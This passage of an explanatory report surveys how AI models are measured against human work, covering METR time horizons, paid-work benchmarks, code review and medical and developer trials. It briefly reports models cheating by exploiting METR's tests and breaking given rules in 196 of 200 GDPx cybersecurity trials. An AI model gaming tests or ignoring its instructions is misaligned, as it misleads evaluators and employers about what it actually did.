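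The world's population is also an unusual reference group. It includes babies and people with dementia, as Romero and colleagues acknowledge, so its average is easier to beat than the average for adults with a secondary education, the group used in Google DeepMind's proposed percentile profiles.

Even perfect estimates would describe how few people can answer each question, not how few can answer many of them. Take 1,000 questions, each of which 1 person in 1,000 can answer. If each question belongs to a different specialism, a typical specialist can answer only one, and a model that answers half is far ahead of everyone. But if the same people can answer all 1,000, they are far ahead of the model. The formula gives the questions the same level in both cases.

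### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time as its scale. It gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures how long skilled people take to complete them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. The model is typically several times faster than the person, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

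METR runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of the human time. If t is the human time, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This has the same shape as the IRT formula, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points are enough to recover the curve. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so

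(289/27)^β = 4, which gives β ≈ 0.585

For a task that takes a person eight hours, or 480 minutes, the chance of success is then

1 / (1 + (480/289)^0.585) ≈ 0.43

or 43%. A horizon of just under five hours may sound like a limit, but the model's chances decline slowly on either side of it. Each doubling of the task's length reduces the odds of success by only about a third. The same curve gives 63% on two-hour tasks and still 22% on tasks that take a person a 40-hour week.

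The slow decline also means that the model isn't very reliable on short tasks. Extending the curve to a success rate of 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds. Two points are far too little data for such a precise estimate, and METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks and be very sensitive to faulty ones. But the estimate does show why "can do five-hour tasks" is a poor summary for an employer who needs the work to be right nearly every time.

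A model with a 50% success rate can be reliable on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If an employer could learn which tasks belong to the first third, the model would be much more useful than one that had a 50% chance of success on every task.

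### The people behind the hours

METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the model and try to finish as quickly as possible. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the task length is two hours. Because METR leaves out failed attempts, a model's time horizon doesn't show how often people failed on the same tasks. Anyone claiming that the model matches these professionals would need to account for those failures.

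These people also come to each task with little or no knowledge of the project, like a new employee or a freelance contractor. In METR's original study, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on a small set of repairs to METR's own software. If that ratio applied to all the tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would fall to between about 16 minutes and an hour when measured against someone who knew the code, although the model's ability would be the same. The longer horizon is more relevant to a company replacing a freelancer, and something closer to the shorter range is more relevant to one replacing an experienced member of the team.

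The result also depends on METR's choice of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set in January 2026, Opus 4.5's horizon rose by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had also affected the figures. The uncertainty is large even on one set of tasks. On the original set, Opus 4.5's range was from just under two hours to more than 20 hours, according to Aigazine.

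### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The uncertainty is much greater for newer models. In June 2026 METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimates depend on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated, meaning it got credit by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. Counting these runs as failures lowers the horizon, and counting them as successes raises it. METR didn't consider the figures robust.

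The scoring of some runs can have such a large effect because METR has few long tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and two of Sol's three values are far above that. As an illustration, if Sol's curve were as steep as Opus 4.5's, horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours would correspond to success rates of about 45%, 70% and 84% on 16-hour tasks. The success rate would less than double while the horizon became about 24 times as long.

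METR can't easily create long tasks by joining short ones together. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a team could split them up. In a real long task, such as debugging a complex system, each step depends on what came before. Someone has to design such tasks, and people have to spend days completing them.

The lowest value seems right for a claim about a model's level, since an employer who wants working software gains nothing from a model that cheats on the test. Some evaluators may want the higher values for other purposes, because a model that cheats successfully may have abilities that the lowest value doesn't reflect.

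### Objections to human time as a measure of difficulty

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by allowing the relationship to be nonlinear. Difficulty for AI hardly rose across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

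A straight line fitted through a flat stretch and a steep one will usually be too shallow for the steep part, so the 43% chance of success calculated for Opus 4.5 on eight-hour tasks may be too high. Fithian doesn't reject time horizons but recommends reading them together with charts that show how closely a task's difficulty for AI tracks the time it takes humans.

*BRIDGE* works in the other direction, using model performance to predict how long new tasks would take people. It places tasks on an IRT scale according to how models perform on them, then links that scale to human completion times. This could help with the shortage of long tasks, because people would not have to spend a week completing each one. But any bend in the relationship between the scale and human times would carry over into the predictions, which would be least certain for tasks longer than those people have timed.

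Another objection is that METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that models can handle. He also says that the gap is growing. METR's cautions are consistent with his first point, though a company's records differ from METR's tests in more than the messiness of the work.

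Horizons also vary between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar trends but very different horizons for other kinds of tasks, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR expects that horizons across all economically valuable tasks would span several orders of magnitude. A single figure for "work" would depend on the mix of tasks, just as an overall percentile depends on the weight given to knowledge and planning.

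METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came out on 20 November. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people much longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Failures like these would be hard to place on a scale of hours, because more time doesn't guarantee good judgment from a person or a model.

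### What a result on each scale supports

| Scale | Example of a result | What it can support | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRT, fitted to models | Ability of 1.5 | The model is well above the average of the models in the data on these items | Where people would be |
| ADeLe's demand levels | 4.3 in knowledge of natural sciences | The model answers about half of the questions at that demand level | How many people would do as well |
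| Levels calibrated to the world's population | Level 3 in knowledge | In principle, how rare a right answer is among people | The model's percentile, or a reliable share of people while the estimates remain weak |
| 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | The model completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled newcomer that long | Its level in other fields, or compared with people who know the project |

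The time horizon comes closest to a claim about work, because it is measured in human working time, which employers pay for. To test whether a model matches a junior software developer, a tester could start with METR's method, but would have to recruit junior developers instead of experienced contractors and record how often they fail as well as how long they take.

ADeLe could help her choose the tasks. If she rated a month of the developers' work on its scales, she could check whether the test makes the same demands. A test that matched the real work in length but required much less attention or social understanding would make the model look better than it is. She would still have to test the developers, because the ratings wouldn't show how well they perform.

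## Testing models on samples of paid work

A firm that wants to know whether a model can draft contracts can give it some to draft and have lawyers read them. The firm then doesn't have to infer the model's drafting ability from its bar exam answers. Inferring ability at work from exam answers is the weakest step in most claims that a model has reached a human level.

The tester still has to assume that the sampled tasks represent the rest of the job, and different samples can produce very different results. According to OpenAI figures in TheWhiteBox, GPT-5.5, which the company released in spring 2026, scored 84.9% on GDPval, a test in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's. It completed 24.0% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test led by the University of California, Berkeley, and 6.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

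### Four tests of paid work

OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025. *DAYJOB* (2026), which introduces a later benchmark of professional work, describes GDPval as 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks. Experts judge whether a model's work or a person's is better, without knowing which is which.

OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 matched or beat experts in about half the cases probably came from an early version of GDPval. By February 2026 the best score was 74%, according to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*.

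If ties count as successes, as they apparently did in the GPT-5 claim, and a share t of the comparisons are ties, two equally good experts would each score

(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

GPT-5.5's work won or tied in 84.9% of comparisons with the professionals' work. Unless about 70% of the comparisons were ties, the judges preferred GPT-5.5's work more often than they preferred the professionals'.

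The newest GDPval results rank models against each other, so they don't show how often any model matches a professional. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, a separate version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is third with 1856. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 10-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 240 real projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. Each project comes with a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. In another, the freelancer had to animate a one-minute advertisement for a tree-care company from only a recorded voiceover.

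The projects took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, for a total of more than 6,000 hours. Evaluators decide whether the model's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass both tests. The best model's rate was 2.5% when the benchmark launched in October 2025. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

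Better test conditions may explain some of this rise. In the 2026 runs, a second agent criticised each draft and the first agent revised it. Each project could take up to 24 hours, with a spending cap of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results, but its chart compares the new scores with older ones from weaker harnesses. The $150 cap is not far below the freelancers' median price of $200.

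The Berkeley test *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, taken mainly from projects that experts had already completed. Yiyou Sun, one of its main authors, told a reporter that his team wanted to check predictions that agents would "surpass humans in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027", according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. The model works on a computer with the relevant software, and programs check most of the results. GPT-5.5 had the best score in June 2026, at 24.0%. On the hardest 38 tasks, the average score across the main combinations of model and harness was below 1%.

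Newer models do much better. Opus 5.5 scores 38.2% on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, an archived leaderboard based on 147 public tasks. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 tasks, it scores 43.4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%. Opus 5.5's scores equal about 56 tasks on the first version and 53 on the second, so its percentage rose because the test became shorter, not because it passed more tasks.

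The most recent of the four tests is GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026. Each of its eleven fields counts equally toward the total score. Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

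| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts devised them | Freelancers' past projects | Mainly experts' past projects | 14 companies that sell training data |
| Context supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Instructions, files and software | A simulated workplace, with about 2,000 files in one finance task |
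| Length | 7 hours on average for people | 29 hours on average for people | Hours to weeks for people | A limit of 8 hours for the model |
| What counts as success | Experts judge the work against a professional's | As good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a client | Passing every check | Passing in one attempt, averaged over three |
| Best score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | 24.0% at launch, 45.9% on the revised set | 12% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

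The differences in model and date don't explain the spread of scores in the last row. Opus 5.5 is newer than GPT-5.5 but gets only 12% on GDPx.

### Where the tasks come from

The kind of work each benchmark tests probably explains much of the difference between results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Epoch AI describes GDPval's tasks as mostly research and writing, which is what language models do best. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of 3D design, architecture, video and audio. A model that writes an excellent report may be unable to produce a usable floor plan.

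Scores also vary widely between fields within a single test. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both averaged roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but less than 25% in education, including partial credit. Sun and colleagues suggest that models have had more practice with tools in fields close to programming. The same models would have reached a higher "professional" level on a test with more mathematics and less education.

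No test covers all paid work, partly because testers need tasks they can grade. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters", for example, because nobody could check the result objectively. They prefer asking the model to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the copy with the original. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects whose results take time to appear, and back-end programming, which was hard to evaluate on their web platform. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford compared agent benchmarks with American employment and found that the benchmarks emphasise software far more than most people's jobs do.

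The organisations behind these tests also have a commercial interest in the results. OpenAI sells models, and models score highest on its test. The other three tests involved companies that sell training data. Scale AI helped create the Remote Labor Index and runs its human evaluations, Snorkel AI helped fund Agents' Last Exam, and 14 start-ups wrote the tasks for GDPx. Low scores are good publicity for these companies, because a score of zero in law, for example, suggests that models need more legal training data.

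None of this shows that anyone distorted a result. Freelancers had finished most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index before anyone thought of using them to test a model, so Scale AI couldn't have written them to be hard. But outsiders can check very little of this, because only 10 of the index's 240 projects and about a tenth of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam are public. The organisers keep the rest private to prevent contamination.

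### How much the model has to find out for itself

Each GDPval task comes with the information needed to do it. SemiAnalysis argues that GDPval therefore leaves out gathering context, which it says is a large part of most real jobs. In GDPx's finance example, by contrast, a fund is buying a majority stake in a snack company, and the model has to search roughly 2,000 files for the relevant facts, according to Under30CEO.

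A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model does a task correctly 85% of the time when it has the right documents, but finds all of them only 20% of the time. If it always fails without them, its success rate in the simulated workplace is

0.20 × 0.85 = 17%

The model writes equally well in both tests. An employer whose staff already collect the documents would get a result closer to 85%, and one who wants the model to do the whole job would get a result closer to 17%.

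A third test in Epoch AI's comparison covers fields such as consulting and corporate law, and gives models much more information than each task requires. Its tasks take people only two hours on average, compared with seven for GDPval, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%, against GDPval's 74%. The extra information may be one reason, but the designers also chose tasks that are hard for models, and a model graded the answers against a checklist. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the extra information affected scores.

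People also struggle with 2,000 unfamiliar files. A junior analyst on her first day might be unable to complete many of the GDPx finance tasks within eight hours, and the published reports on the test give no human success rate. A score of zero therefore shows that a model can't do this work unsupervised, but it doesn't show that the model is below the level of a junior analyst.

### Length

Success rates on the Remote Labor Index don't fall as projects get longer, and may even rise slightly, so project length doesn't seem to explain the low scores. METR's time horizons, by contrast, rest on the finding that models fail more often at software tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety concludes that a time horizon can't summarise performance on work as varied as the index's projects. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which a trained musician can do quickly, but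 they can produce some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

This result is less certain than it sounds, because GPT-5.5 succeeded on only 15 projects and Opus 4.8 on only 20, leaving few successes at each length. Length may also matter within one kind of work, such as 3D modelling, even if it doesn't matter across all kinds. Even so, length alone can't explain why models do so much better on GDPval.

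### Who judges the work, and by what standard

Experts often disagree about professional work. On GDPval's public tasks, human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, according to SemiAnalysis, as cited by Under30CEO. But Mazeika and colleagues report agreement above 94% among their evaluators.

The second figure sounds much better, but it may mostly reflect how bad the models' work was. Suppose that two evaluators each accept 2.5% of projects at random. They would agree in

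0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95%

of cases, because both would reject nearly everything. High agreement of this kind says little about whether evaluators agree on the few projects that might deserve acceptance. On GDPval, two people who tossed coins to pick the better piece of work would agree only half the time, so 71% does show some shared judgement.

Human judges are expensive, so automated ones are attractive. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index that opens and inspects the files. The center adjusted the judge until its overall acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%, but it accepted far too much of the work done by newer models.

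| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

A judge that looked only at the picture in GPT-5.5's bathroom design would have missed a problem with the work. The client had asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of the redesigned room. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model supposedly behind it was crude and misshapen. The automated judge did rank the models in roughly the right order, so it could still be useful for that, but it can't measure how many projects a client would accept.

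The standard for success can affect a result as much as the choice of judge. On the easiest tasks in Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 averaged 64.7% but passed only 38.1% of tasks. Some benchmarks publish both kinds of result. According to the survey *Work Agents* (2026), *Odysseys*, which tests long tasks on the web and in files, has an average score for meeting requirements and a separate rate of perfect completion.

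GDPval compares the model's work with a professional's, which doesn't establish whether a client would accept it. The model's report can be better than the person's and still contain an error that no client would accept, or be worse and still be usable. The Remote Labor Index requires the model's work to be both acceptable and as good as the freelancer's, which is the strictest of these standards. It may be too strict for measuring a typical freelancer's level. Freelancers chose which projects to sell as samples of their work, and the researchers then removed those that seemed unsuitable, so another competent freelancer wouldn't match all of them.

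The automation rate also counts every project equally, whatever its price. A model that completes nine projects worth $200 each and fails one worth $10,000 has an automation rate of 90%, but earns only 15% of the money. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also report dollars earned. The difference matters in their sample because the average project cost $633, about three times the median.

### METR's review of code that passed its tests

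A programmer's change to software usually has to satisfy a human reviewer as well as automated tests. In March 2026 METR investigated how often models' repairs from SWE-bench Verified would satisfy such a reviewer. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Two came from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one from pytest, which runs software tests.

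The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether good work was failing the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a change came from a model or a person. They either accepted each one or requested revisions, as they would in their own projects, except that they ignored missing tests and couldn't run the usual automated checks.

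A maintainer may reject a good change because of personal taste, and METR wanted to allow for this. It added 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. A model whose work was as good as these human-written changes would therefore also score about 68%, so METR divides each model's result by 0.68:

adjusted acceptance = acceptance / 0.68

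A model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted score was 24.2 percentage points below the automated test score, and the unadjusted acceptance rate was 34.9 points below it.

These two gaps are enough to recover the averages. Let A be the average test score and M the average share of tasks on which the maintainers accepted the model's change, both in percent. Then

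A − M = 34.9 and A − M/0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives M/0.68 − M = 10.7. The maintainers therefore accepted the models' work on about 23% of the tasks (M), while the models passed the tests on about 58% (A). The adjustment raises the acceptance rate to about 33%, but even then, over 40% of the changes that passed the tests would not have been good enough.

The size of the gap depends on those 47 human-written changes, and METR's margin of error doesn't include the uncertainty about them. Because there are so few, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be between 55% and 81%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at the low end of that range and about 30 at the high end. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old changes, which would have raised the human rate and widened the gap.

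METR assumed that a change that failed the tests would also fail the review. The 31 failed changes support this assumption, since they covered 27 problems and the maintainers accepted a repair for only one of them. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many more faulty tests, but it concentrated on problems that a model kept failing.

The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the software. They rejected others that worked because the code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A model might well correct these last faults if someone pointed them out.

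METR's main caveat is that the models had only one attempt, whereas human developers normally receive comments and revise their work. The 47 human-written changes had already been accepted into their projects, so the study compares models' first submissions with people's finished work. METR says it isn't claiming that the models lack the ability to pass review, and it expects better instructions to solve many of the problems.

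The models are also old. The most recent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, a year before Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. METR found some evidence that acceptance was improving 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference mostly disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best of their time. We can't tell from the study whether the gap is now wider or narrower than 24 points.

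The other tests would also be better if they used human work as a control, as METR does. If evaluators for the Remote Labor Index accepted only half of the projects when a second freelancer did them, Fable 5's 15.8% would be about a third of a freelancer's rate. A firm can make the same comparison on a smaller scale. In a hypothetical example, an accounting firm gives a senior accountant 200 sets of monthly accounts, half prepared by employees and half by a model, without saying which is which. She accepts 80 of the employees' and 52 of the model's, so the model reaches 65% of the employees' rate. After one round of comments, she accepts 96 and 84, which raises the model to 88% of their rate. The firm also learns how much extra reviewing that improvement required.

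The number of tasks also matters. Under30CEO advises businesses to test AI products on five real tasks, which is a sensible way to notice obvious failures. But if a model succeeds on four of the five, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

### Finding the work, sharing it and living with the result

In all four tests, the model is given tasks that someone has already chosen. Freelancers usually get a brief too, but many employees have to notice problems themselves, such as an unhappy customer or a report that addresses the wrong question. A model that completes every task it receives might still be unable to decide which tasks are worth doing.

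The model also works mostly alone. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required interaction with people, so they did not test whether a model could get a vague client to explain what he wanted or persuade a colleague to send a missing file. The remaining work is probably easier for models to do without help, and it leaves out much of what a manager or a nurse does.

The model also doesn't have to deal with the later consequences of its work. An employee who takes a shortcut in January may spend March repairing the damage, and she learns from it. Researchers have begun to test longer stretches of work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) connects professional assignments so that experience from one can help with the next. It also describes *ClawMark*, a benchmark in which a task lasts several days and the information changes along the way. A few days is still much shorter than a year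 of responsibility for a client's accounts.

A finished product also may not show how the model produced it. In GDPx's tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend), models broke at least one of the rules they had been given in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, according to Tamindir. An employer who saw only the completed work might have been satisfied with some of it, but she would be much less satisfied if she learned that the model had ignored her instructions.

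## Checking test results against what happens in use

In tests of paid work, a model receives a task and returns a result. In most actual use, a person decides what to tell the model, which parts of its answer to believe and what to do next. At work, that person's output often passes through colleagues before a customer sees it. Studies of models in use can therefore measure three things: what the model does alone, what a person achieves with it, and what an organisation gains.

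A model's accuracy on a task can differ widely from its effect on a worker's output or a company's. Suppose a model drafts a correct reply to 90% of the letters an insurer receives. A clerk who uses it answers only 30% more letters a day, because she still reads every draft. The insurer settles only 5% more claims, because a manager still approves each one. A claim that a model has reached a human level is usually about its accuracy, but supporters and critics often cite the effects on workers' and companies' output.

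### Medical advice for the public

A trial led by the University of Oxford, published in February 2026, tested AI models both on their own and with people using them. Doctors helped write the ten medical scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) working on their own identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance, in 56.3%.

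The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of the models or their usual methods, mostly a search engine. People with a model identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that they did worse at diagnosis than people who used search tools, who were right more than 40% of the time.

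The models alone scored about 60 percentage points higher than their users at naming the condition, but only 12 points higher at choosing the action. Most of the models' diagnostic knowledge never reached the users. But even alone, the models chose the right action only about 56% of the time, so people who followed their advice perfectly would have done no better. A high score for diagnosis would have been a bad guide to how well the models chose the action, which is the decision that matters most to a patient.

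The researchers studied about 30 of the conversations in detail. About half of the mistakes seemed to come from what users typed, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). One participant mentioned severe stomach pains but not where or how often they occurred, and the model suggested indigestion instead of gallstones. The models also made their own errors. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that answers often mixed good and bad advice, which users struggled to tell apart. Some users also ignored a correct diagnosis.

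Two participants given the same scenario described a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o sent that person to the emergency room. The other called it "terrible", and GPT-4o suggested rest in a dark room. Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, commented that "very, very small words make very big differences", but "suddenly" matters medically because a sudden, extremely severe headache is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. The second participant left it out, and GPT-4o didn't ask about it. The stiff neck and sensitivity to light should have prompted caution anyway, so the user and the model both contributed to the failure.

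Getting such facts out of a patient is part of a doctor's job. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most medical tests skip this step by giving the model a case that someone has already described well. The Oxford trial included the step, but it had no group of participants who chatted with a doctor. If doctors had identified 80% of the conditions through the same text chat, most of the loss would reflect a weakness in the models. If doctors had identified only 40%, the more likely cause would be the set-up, in which participants had to describe illnesses they didn't have. Without that comparison, the trial shows that the models didn't help these users, but not how far the models were from a doctor's level.

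The models are also old. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o and says its current models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question, but more questions don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

In a newer study, the model conducted the interview itself. Google's AMIE took medical histories from 98 patients before their appointments at a Boston hospital between April and November 2025. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the clinicians who watched the conversations never had to stop one for safety. They flagged one invented statement and clarified five cases. These results are encouraging, but zero stops in 98 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) points out that the study had no comparison group, that it took place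 at one hospital and that Google's parent company funded it. The study shows that AMIE can take a history under supervision, but it doesn't show whether patients do better with it.

Doctors who use a model also have to decide when to believe it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions. The model's help raised their accuracy overall, but they also followed it into mistakes. If a is the share of cases the model gets right, r the doctors' accuracy in those cases and s their accuracy in the rest, their overall accuracy with the model is

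a × r + (1 − a) × s

Suppose that doctors are right 70% of the time when working alone. With a model's help, they are right 90% of the time when the model is right and 40% when it is wrong. A model that is right in 86% of cases raises their accuracy to 83%, but one that is right in only half of them lowers it to 65%. The same doctors, relying on models in the same way, can therefore become more or less accurate depending on the cases they see.

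### A trial with laboratory novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. A later analysis pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but its range of 0.74 to 2.62 also includes no benefit. The trial is reasonable evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't give novices a very large advantage, such as a tenfold one. It can't show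 that those models were useless, and it doesn't cover the more capable models released since.

### How much faster developers work

METR's first trial of AI coding tools, from early 2025, is now mainly of historical interest. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Quartz, 2026).

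METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study.

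A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out tasks that AI would speed up. For example, a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves her 20% overall. If she keeps three of those four out of the trial, the remaining seven tasks take 6.5 hours instead of 7, and the measured saving is only 7%. For this reason, METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the one it measured.

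Other methods produce much higher figures. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. In another study, METR had a language model estimate how long 5,305 coding sessions by seven staff members would have taken without AI. The implied speedups ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the real gain. One reason is that people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. If a chart would take three hours by hand and AI produces it in ten minutes, the apparent speedup is 18-fold, even if the chart was worth little more than ten minutes of work.

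### A company that doubled its output of code

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes, usually for colleagues to review, and merging adds those changes to the software.

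The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But some of that rise might have happened without AI. When the researchers compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate was that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level. Two other methods put the average effect since adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither figure was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate gains that grow with use.

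The extra pull requests seem to reflect real work. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in the number of pull requests. But the company had unusually good conditions, including unlimited access to AI tools, and the researchers consider its gains closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

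The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total also grew, the number without one roughly quadrupled. Automated reviewers covered much of the difference.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That measure wouldn't reveal code that works now but will be hard to maintain. Approval without comment is weaker evidence of quality than a careful review. METR's maintainers rejected many changes that had passed automated tests. He and colleagues say they haven't shown the value of the added code.

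### From code to finished products

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effect further with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work on their own.

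| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
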